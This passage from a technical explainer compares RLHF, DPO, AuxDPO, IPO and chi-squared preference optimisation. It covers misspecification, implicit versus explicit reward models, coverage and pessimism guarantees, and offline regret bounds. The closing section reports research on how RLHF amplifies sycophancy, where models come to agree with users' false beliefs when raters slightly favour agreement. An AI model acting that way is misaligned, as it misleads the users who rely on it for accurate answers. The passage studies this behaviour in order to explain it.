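The gradient $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ measures how a response's log-probability changes as the parameters move away from their starting values $\theta_0$. The Fisher information $F$ is the average of the squared gradient. In the example, the gradients for Good, Best and Poor are 1, −1 and 0. The average of reward times gradient is $-1/3$ and $F$ is $2/3$, so with $\beta = 10$ the formula gives $\theta = -0.05$.

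Adding the same amount to the rewards of Good and Best leaves that average unchanged, so $\delta$ can take any values that are equal for Good and Best. The difference between the two must then come from $\theta$ alone, which again gives $-0.05$, while $\delta$ accounts for the comparisons with Poor. Minimizing the loss now fits all three pairs exactly, and the counts no longer affect the result as long as every pair appears in the data.

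The proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF covers only large $\beta$. Gopalan and colleagues also simulated the example with 50 comparisons of Good with Poor and 5 of each other pair. DPO reached an expected reward of 0.895, IPO 0.969 and AuxDPO 1.199. The DPO result corresponds to $\beta = 1$. At that value, AuxDPO's $\theta$ of −0.50 is only about halfway to the exact RLHF optimum, which is near −1 and has an expected reward of about 1.42.

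They then tested AuxDPO on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models on RewardBench v2, which contains chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. For training, they used either data from the same benchmark or UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. AuxDPO ranked the better response first more often than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO beat it in one. With UltraFeedback training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.3 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly after AuxDPO, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO and 25.4 per cent before either.

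In a further experiment, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network training could change. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, as expected if DPO's problem is that the policy has too little freedom.

I'm less sure that the larger gains come from fixing misspecification. The theory concerns a network with fewer parameters than there are responses, but the network in the experiments had far more parameters than the dataset had responses. The gradients of the few responses in a batch are then almost certainly linearly independent, so only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the restriction exactly. The implementation for large models therefore replaces the restriction with a penalty and adds a term that pushes $\delta$ away from zero. The language-model tests also had no RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether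 AuxDPO moved the models towards the RLHF optimum.

### When the reward model is the one that falls short

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about DPO and RLHF in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They study reward models that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features of a response, and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of $d_P$ features. They judge each method by how far the resulting policy's true expected reward falls short of the highest achievable, without a KL penalty.

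When both forms are adequate, RLHF's estimation error after $n$ comparisons is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. DPO's is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$, which becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ when $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy needs 10,000, DPO needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, ignoring constants and how well the data cover each set of features.

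They then suppose that the true reward is not a weighted sum of the reward features, and that the closest such sum is off by up to $\varepsilon$. The bound on RLHF's shortfall gains a constant term, $2\varepsilon$, which more data cannot remove. The bound for DPO gains at most a term proportional to $\beta$, which disappears as the sample size $n$ grows if $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that RLHF must lose $2\varepsilon$.

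Nika and colleagues still assume that the policy can represent $\pi^*$. Since $\log\pi^*$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt, this amounts to assuming that the policy's features can express the true reward and the reward model's features can't. Gopalan and colleagues instead assume a perfect reward model and a policy too restricted to match it. The first analysis therefore favours DPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences, and the second favours RLHF, which learns a reward model first.

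Shrinking $\beta$ would not help DPO in the one-parameter example. With the 50-to-5 mix, DPO converges to $\beta\theta = 0.4$, so $\theta$ grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. In the limit, the policy always gives Good, for a reward of 1, when it could have given Best nearly every time, for a reward close to 2.

The term in the DPO bound that is supposed to vanish as $\beta$ goes to zero is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ of the best policy the network can represent. Nika and colleagues assume that this divergence stays bounded, but $\pi^*$ changes with $\beta$. By the same identity as before, the product approaches the gap between the highest possible reward and the expected reward of the best representable policy. It vanishes only if the network can represent a policy whose expected reward is nearly the highest possible.

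### How well the two kinds of reward generalise

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it's not obvious that either the reward model or the policy has richer features. A separate, or explicit, reward model adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into a number, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

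Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons and measured how often each ranked the preferred response first. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equal, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

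*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap to wording. The researchers trained four small models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with agreement as the preferred answer. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing.

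The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making one expression of agreement more likely can make its synonyms less likely. Razin and colleagues study a simplified case in which responses are a single token long and training changes only the network's final layer. They prove that an implicit reward then does no better than chance on tokens that weren't in the training data, however good the network's internal representations are. An explicit reward can still rank those tokens correctly.

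These failures have a different cause from the one in the three-response example. A large network could probably represent a reward that treats paraphrases alike, but it doesn't learn one from a limited set of comparisons. The disadvantage of implicit rewards also depends on the test. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did at least as well as explicit ones when the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead even when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, so the evidence on new subject matter is mixed.

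A model can also rank responses well without being able to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than an explicit reward model's 98.0 per cent, yet the model could not write a single correct route. Their theory shows that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so correct answers that started with a total probability of one in a trillion would remain very unlikely.

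Lin and colleagues tested whether the difference in ranking affects the final policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, had it write new responses, labelled those with a reward model and ran DPO again. Before the extra rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1 per cent. After two rounds, it was 13.9 per cent with an explicit reward model as the labeller and 11.1 per cent with DPO's implicit reward. Both versions used DPO to update the policy, so the explicit reward model's advantage came from better labels for the new responses. The test covered only one small model and one benchmark.

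## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Even if a network can represent the ideal policy, it has to learn that policy from a limited number of comparisons, and in DPO these are fixed before training begins. How far the trained policy falls short of the ideal depends on the number of comparisons and on whether they include the kinds of response the policy comes to favour.

### Regret and coverage

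Theorists usually treat learning from preferences as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees some context, chooses an action, and has feedback only on actions that someone has already tried. Here the context is the prompt and the action is a whole response. In the standard setting, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt independently, and a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks one. The learner receives $n$ of these comparisons and returns a policy $\hat\pi$.

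Let $V(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, without any KL penalty. The usual measure of failure is regret, $V(\pi_c) - V(\hat\pi)$, which is the true expected reward lost by using $\hat\pi$ instead of a comparison policy $\pi_c$. Here $\pi_c$ could be the best possible policy, the reference policy, or anything in between.

Low regret is harder to achieve than accurate prediction. A reward model can predict raters' choices well on new pairs from the reference policy and still lead to a bad policy, because the trained policy's score depends on the responses it picks, which may be rare or missing in the data. Huang and colleagues, who introduced an alternative to DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this a counterfactual problem rather than ordinary overfitting, because the data contain no feedback on other answers the model could have given.

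The coverage coefficient, also called concentrability, measures how well data from the reference policy represent another policy:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for every other policy. In the earlier example with three answers, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ has a coefficient of $0.279^2/0.6 + 0.379^2/0.3 + 0.343^2/0.1 = 1.78$.

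| Policy | Coverage coefficient | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 1.78 | 0.30 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 4.60 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 10 | 2.30 |

The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Comparisons don't determine the reward's constant for each prompt, so one can shift the learned reward until its average over the reference policy's responses is correct. Let $e(y)$ be the remaining error for response $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square of this error over the reference policy's responses. For any policy $\pi$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

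$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\varepsilon$$

The estimated reward of a policy that always gives C can therefore be wrong by up to $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon$, or about three times the typical error on the reference policy's own responses.

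### Pessimism

Suppose a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, $\hat V(\pi)$. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon$. The first term bounds how much the learner underestimated the comparison policy, and the second bounds how much it overestimated its own choice. Because we don't know in advance which policy the learner will choose, a guarantee has to assume that the data cover every candidate well. This assumption fails for a language model, since some candidates generate responses that the reference policy almost never generates.

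Pessimism removes the second term. The learner subtracts the possible error from each policy's estimate and picks the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi) - \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$. Then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi_c) - \sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(\pi_c) - 2\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\,\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score. Regret therefore depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not on how well they cover $\hat\pi$. This is called a single-policy guarantee, as opposed to an all-policy one.

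With the reference policy as the comparison, the coefficient is 1, so a pessimistic learner ends up at most $2\varepsilon$ below its starting point in true reward. Exact RLHF has a similar guarantee, but only for the reward model's estimate of reward. If the best answer hardly appears in the data, its coefficient is enormous and the pessimistic learner's bound is too loose to be useful. The learner is then guaranteed only to come close to the best policy that the data do cover.

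### A guarantee for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved a single-policy guarantee for learning from comparisons. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, such as the output of a pretrained network with its last layer removed. Maximum likelihood estimates the weights accurately in the directions in which the features of the compared responses differ, but may be far off in other directions.

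They give an example with four responses in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. Their pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the data, scores each policy by the worst of them, and returns the policy with the best such score. In the same example, its regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In general, ignoring a small regularisation term, its regret against the best policy is with probability $1-\delta$ at most

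$$\frac{K}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,y^*_x) - v\big]\Big\|$$

where $K$ is a constant, $\phi$ gives the features, $y^*_x$ is the best response to $x$, and $\Sigma$ averages the outer products of the feature differences between compared responses. $\Lambda$ does the same job as $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$ and involves only the best policy. The vector $v$ can be anything, because only differences in reward matter. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparisons between them reveal nothing about the first weight, and $\Lambda$ can be arbitrarily large when $v$ is zero. Setting $v$ to (1, 0) removes the shared feature and brings $\Lambda$ down to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

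The same analysis covers raters who rank several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also converges to the right reward, but fitting whole rankings uses the data more efficiently when there are many comparisons.

Nobody can run this algorithm directly on a neural network, because it has to search over every reward that fits the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training is a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues disagree with them mainly about whether the KL penalty is strong enough for this.

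### What near-certain choices teach

The factor $1/\gamma$ in the linear guarantee grows quickly with the largest possible reward, $B$. Because $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{-B} + e^{B})$, the factor is 4 when $B$ is 0 and about 150 when $B$ is 5. Here $\gamma$ is the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss at a reward gap of $B$, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the fitted gap moves away from its best value.

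The loss is almost flat when the reward gap between two answers is large. Raters pick the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8 per cent of the time when it is 6, and a learner needs a great many comparisons to tell these rates apart. The learned reward can therefore have a large error even when the excess loss is small.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study this effect across DPO, IPO and many of their variants. They treat each method as minimising some loss on the data, rather than deriving it from the RLHF objective, and ask when the minimiser is a good policy. They bound how far the learned policy falls short of a benchmark, and the bound depends on the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data. The benchmark is weaker than the best policy available to online training, because earlier work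 had shown that methods of this type cannot reach that policy in general. For DPO with Bradley-Terry raters, the benchmark is the RLHF optimum.

IPO's squared loss has the same curvature at every gap, so it avoids the flat region. In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, which they attribute to the curvature. Tang and colleagues found no such difference after tuning $\beta$. The curvature argument also concerns only how precisely each loss determines its own optimum, and the two optima differ.

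The same experiment tested the normalising policy, the policy whose probabilities a method divides by. DPO and IPO divide by the reference policy's probabilities, while several variants, including SimPO, compare raw log-probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues found that dropping the division made the learned policy slightly but consistently worse, as their theory predicts. A plausible reason is that raw log-probabilities depend heavily on response length. Dividing by the reference policy's probabilities cancels most of this dependence, so the loss has to fit a narrower range of values.

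### Why a KL penalty is too weak

A policy that shifts probability to rare responses can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy but a large coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy moves 1 per cent of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts. The KL divergence is only 0.08, so the penalty barely increases. The coverage coefficient is about 101, which means the policy's estimated reward can be wrong by ten times the typical error.

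Huang and colleagues build an example with one prompt and four responses, which we can call Safe, Poor, Rare 1 and Rare 2. The reference policy gives Safe half the time, each Rare response with probability $1/(2n)$, and Poor the rest of the time. Safe has a reward of 0.5 and Poor a reward of 0. One Rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. With $n$ comparisons, there is a chance of about 13.5 per cent that neither Rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess which one has the reward of 1.

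Suppose it guesses Rare 2, but the good response is Rare 1. With 1,000 comparisons and $\beta$ at 0.05, DPO gives Rare 2 with probability 0.957 and Safe with probability 0.043. Its true expected reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for always answering Safe. The data were good enough to show that Safe is a decent answer, since Safe's coverage coefficient is only 2.

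DPO has also lowered the probability of every response in the dataset, including the ones raters preferred. The probability goes to a response that nobody compared, because the model has extrapolated a high reward for it. Researchers have often seen DPO reduce the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses during training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this example shows one way it can happen.

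A larger $\beta$ helps in this case. At $\beta = 0.145$, roughly the best value, DPO gives Safe with probability 0.94. But Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which Safe beats the alternatives by only a small margin, so a large $\beta$ leaves too much probability on the worse answers. They prove that, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, DPO's regret against a well-covered policy is at least of order $1/\log n$ whatever the value of $\beta$. Halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

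Several groups had proposed making DPO pessimistic by adding a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. The proposal starts from the sound idea that the learner should pick the policy that does best under the least favourable reward compatible with the data. To get a practical loss, the groups swapped the order, choosing the reward first and the policy second. The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of rewards that a neural network can represent doesn't generally have this property.

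In the four-response example, the rewards that favour Rare 1 and Rare 2 are mirror images, so the extra term treats them equally and doesn't stop the learner from committing to one of them. If the average of the two were also allowed, the extra term would select it. That average gives Safe and both Rare responses a reward of 0.5, and the resulting policy would nearly always answer Safe. Huang and colleagues prove that, without convexity, DPO with the fine-tuning term has the same $1/\log n$ problem as plain DPO.

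### A penalty that tracks coverage

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big)^2\right] = \tfrac12\big(C^{\pi} - 1\big)$$

Apart from a constant, penalising this divergence is the same as penalising the coverage coefficient, so it implements pessimism directly. The earlier argument subtracted $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$, which is at most $\beta C^{\pi} + \varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. A learner who subtracts $\beta C^{\pi}$ therefore has the same kind of guarantee, with two extra terms. The term $\beta C^{\pi_c}$ comes from being too cautious about the comparison policy, and a term of order $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ comes from not being cautious enough.

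The new penalty also has a version without a reward model. For a single prompt, write $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. With a penalty of $\beta$ times the sum of the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences, the condition for an optimum is again that small trades of probability don't help, and it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where the KL penalty alone gave $\beta\log z$. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a $\chi^2$ penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula fails there. Any positive weight on the KL term, up to the weight on the $\chi^2$ term, gives the same guarantee. Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation or $\chi$PO, is DPO with $\log z$ replaced by $z + \log z$ for both responses, and with the difference between them limited to a fixed range.

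The extra $z$ heavily penalizes increasing a response's probability many times over. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the mixed penalty limits this growth to a factor of about $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 21 and 485 million. In the four-response example, with the same wrong guess and the same $\beta$, $\chi$PO's policy gives Safe with probability 0.995 and Rare 2 with probability 0.005, for a true reward of 0.497.

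The theorem assumes that raters follow Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and $R$, that the pairs come from the reference policy, that the network can represent the optimum for the mixed penalty, and that no policy the network can produce has an implicit reward gap larger than some $G$. Then, for a suitable $\beta$, and with probability $1-\delta$, the regret against a comparison policy is at most a constant times

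$$G\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can produce. The right $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi_c}$. A developer who doesn't know it can choose $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound then contains $C^{\pi_c}$ in place of its square root.

Taken literally, the bound is useless for a large model. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each give $\log|\Pi|$ of about 90 billion, and $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. Coverage coefficients of long texts are also very large. If tokens are independent, a policy with a coefficient of only 1.05 per token has a coefficient of $1.05^{200}$, about 17,000, for a 200-token answer. The theorem is more useful for comparing methods, because it shows that $\chi$PO avoids a weakness that DPO has under the same assumptions.

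Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a standard dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
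| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of one pass with $\beta$ at 0.05, there is no clear difference between DPO and $\chi$PO. $\chi$PO is much more robust to long training and weak regularisation, which fits the theory. But the same $\beta$ doesn't give the same strength of penalty in the two methods, and $\chi$PO's policy stayed closer to the reference throughout, so the results at 0.005 may partly show that DPO needs a larger $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ and stops early would have gained little from switching from DPO to $\chi$PO in this experiment.

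### When preferences have no single reward

These guarantees depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Without it, preferences can be cyclic, and Huang and colleagues seek a policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. They prove that good coverage of such a policy is no longer enough. In their construction, raters follow one of two known preference patterns, and under either one the reference policy covers an ideal policy to within a factor of 2. With any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the learner returns, under one of the patterns, a policy that some rival beats at least 53 per cent of the time on average.

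To know that a policy does well against every rival, the learner also needs data on the rivals. Huang and colleagues show that an iterative version of $\chi$PO, in which the policy competes with its own earlier versions, works if the data cover some nearly best opponent for each policy. This requirement is stronger than covering one good policy but weaker than covering everything.

### If the penalised objective is the goal

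Both the KL penalty and DPO look better if the goal is the RLHF objective rather than true expected reward. On that objective, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\pi^*$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If the learned reward is slightly wrong, the resulting policy's shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, where $e$ is the reward error and the variance is over the responses of $\pi^*$. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, overrating C by 0.1 gives a shortfall of about 0.001, and halving the error reduces it to a quarter of that. With $n$ comparisons, the variance shrinks like $1/n$, so the shortfall does too, whereas regret in true reward generally shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

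*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pessimistic method achieves this fast rate when the data cover $\pi^*$, and that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$. Earlier results had required coverage of every policy or reached only the slow rate. The paper's main analysis assumes that the learner sees noisy rewards, and the paper also extends it to comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same rate for a forward KL penalty, also with a pessimistic method.

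*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data is needed in the simplest case, with $S$ prompts, $A$ possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and no sharing of information between responses. The algorithm subtracts an allowance from each response's average observed reward, and the allowance is larger for responses that appear less often. With one prompt, 1,000 responses and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.07 for a response with 10,000 observations and 0.65 for one with 100. A response that averages 0.9 over 100 observations therefore scores 0.25, while one that averages 0.6 over 10,000 scores 0.53. The algorithm then multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ as usual, using the reduced rewards.

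Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is of order $SAC/(\beta n)$ when the penalty strength $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{SAC/n}$, and falls at the slower rate $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ when $\beta$ is below that threshold. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ raises any response's probability. No algorithm can do better in either range.

Ji and colleagues also report a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues on whether the KL penalty is enough by itself. A policy built from the fitted reward without pessimism reaches the fast rate, but the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The KL penalty also limits the growth of any response's probability to this same factor, so a strong penalty keeps the policy to responses that the reference policy already covers. When $\beta$ is smaller, the policy can move so far from the reference that the guarantee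 means little unless the learner adds pessimism.

Changing the goal doesn't fix DPO in the four-response example. At $\beta = 0.05$, the RLHF objective with the true reward would itself give Rare 1 probability 0.957, about 1,900 times its probability under the reference, and a thousand comparisons from the reference policy can't identify that target. A $\chi^2$ penalty changes the target as well as the method. Zhao and colleagues prove that for penalties with enough curvature, which include $\chi^2$ but not reverse KL, the fast rate requires neither pessimism nor coverage, because the penalised optimum stays close enough to the data.

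So KL regularisation suffices in one case, when the penalised objective is the real goal and $\beta$ is large compared with the range of rewards. This again raises the question of what $\beta$ stands for, because a fast rate of convergence to $\pi^*$ is useful only to the extent that $\pi^*$ is a good policy.

### Comparisons that training adds

The policy's own samples can help in two ways, only one of which needs raters. Without raters, a developer can have the policy write responses during training and use them to measure its KL divergence from the reference policy, as RLHF does and DPO doesn't. In the three-answer example, if raters compared only B and C, DPO's loss was the same for every probability of A. Adding a small penalty on this KL divergence would bring A's probability to about 0.63, close to the reference policy's 0.6. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting away from the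 reference, but it doesn't show how good A is.

New labels can reveal which rare response is bad. Suppose the policy in the four-response example starts to answer with Rare 2, and raters compare those answers with Safe. If Rare 2 is the bad response, they prefer Safe 62 per cent of the time, and about 25 comparisons are enough, on average, to favour the correct reward by 20 to 1. In data from the reference policy, Rare 2 appears in about one comparison in 1,000 when $n$ is 1,000, so collecting 25 such comparisons would take around 25,000 labels.

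Huang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2024) for the result that DPO-like methods need data covering all policies, and that good coverage of the comparison policy alone is not enough. They group Song and colleagues' work with methods that combine offline preference data with online feedback. They say single-policy guarantees are straightforward to obtain in that setting, but that fresh feedback is costly and not always available.

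Fully online methods can work without a good initial dataset. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) gives an offline bound of the form $\kappa\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the existing data cover the comparison policy. Its online bound has nearly the same form, but $\kappa$ becomes the coverability of the policy class, the coverage that the best possible data-collecting policy would give. In the three-answer example, data from a policy that gives each answer equally often cover any policy with a coefficient of at most 3, whereas data from the reference policy cover a policy that always gives C with a coefficient of 10.

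An online learner can also be optimistic, because if it overrates a response, the policy soon generates that response and raters mark it down. An offline learner gets no new ratings to correct the mistake. One online method uses the DPO loss with the sign of the supervised fine-tuning term reversed, which pushes the policy away from the responses it already has. Huang and colleagues note with some surprise that this version has strong guarantees without the convexity condition that its offline counterpart needs.

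More comparisons, online or offline, also make up for labels that are wrong at random. Weng and colleagues show that if a known fraction of labels flip at random, a learner that allows for this still reaches the right answer but needs more data, about four times as many comparisons when a quarter of the labels are flipped. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels instead come from an arbitrary source, both the offline and the online bounds gain a term proportional to $\alpha$ that doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

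## When the comparisons reward the wrong thing

If most raters make the same mistake, RLHF and DPO treat it as a preference. Even with unlimited data, good coverage and a network that can represent the ideal policy, they converge on a policy that repeats the mistake. In the example of the typo and the drug dose, most raters chose the better answer, but here most choose the worse one. A reward model can also make errors that its raters didn't, for instance by learning to score length when they were choosing for content. The harm from either kind of error depends on how optimisation magnifies it.

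### A small bias towards agreement

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to go along with what a user believes, even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the RLHF optimum does to it. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour, for example by being 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Because $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the change in the behaviour as

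$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Optimising the RLHF objective makes any given behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's responses. The same is true of DPO whenever the two methods share an optimum.

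Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60 per cent of the time. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all corrections do, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, the values of $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction, so $Z$ is 1.15 and the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives an increase of 9 percentage points, so the optimal policy agrees 39 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $1.5^4$, about 5.1, and the policy agrees 68 per cent of the time.

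The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees, from the same 30 per cent start, for raters with different leanings.

| $\beta$ | Raters pick agreement 40% of the time | 55% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 39% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 49% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 96% |

The raters in the last column choose wrongly only slightly more often than chance, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the model is wrong nearly every time. In the 40 per cent column, where most raters prefer the correction, the same mechanism removes sycophancy. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the 60 per cent raters and $\beta = 0.25$, a model that started at 1 per cent would reach about 5 per cent.

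Rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so whether training increases agreement can depend on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, the direction depends on the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. If choices fit Bradley-Terry, this gap equals the average log-odds with which raters pick agreement, so the reward reflects their bias. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high rewards can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while most corrections have 0 and a few have much more. If one correction in ten has a reward of 3, agreement rises from 30 to 34 per cent at $\beta = 2$, but falls to 29 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 7 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could produce the opposite pattern, so a test on a lightly trained model can wrongly predict the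 direction of change under heavier training.

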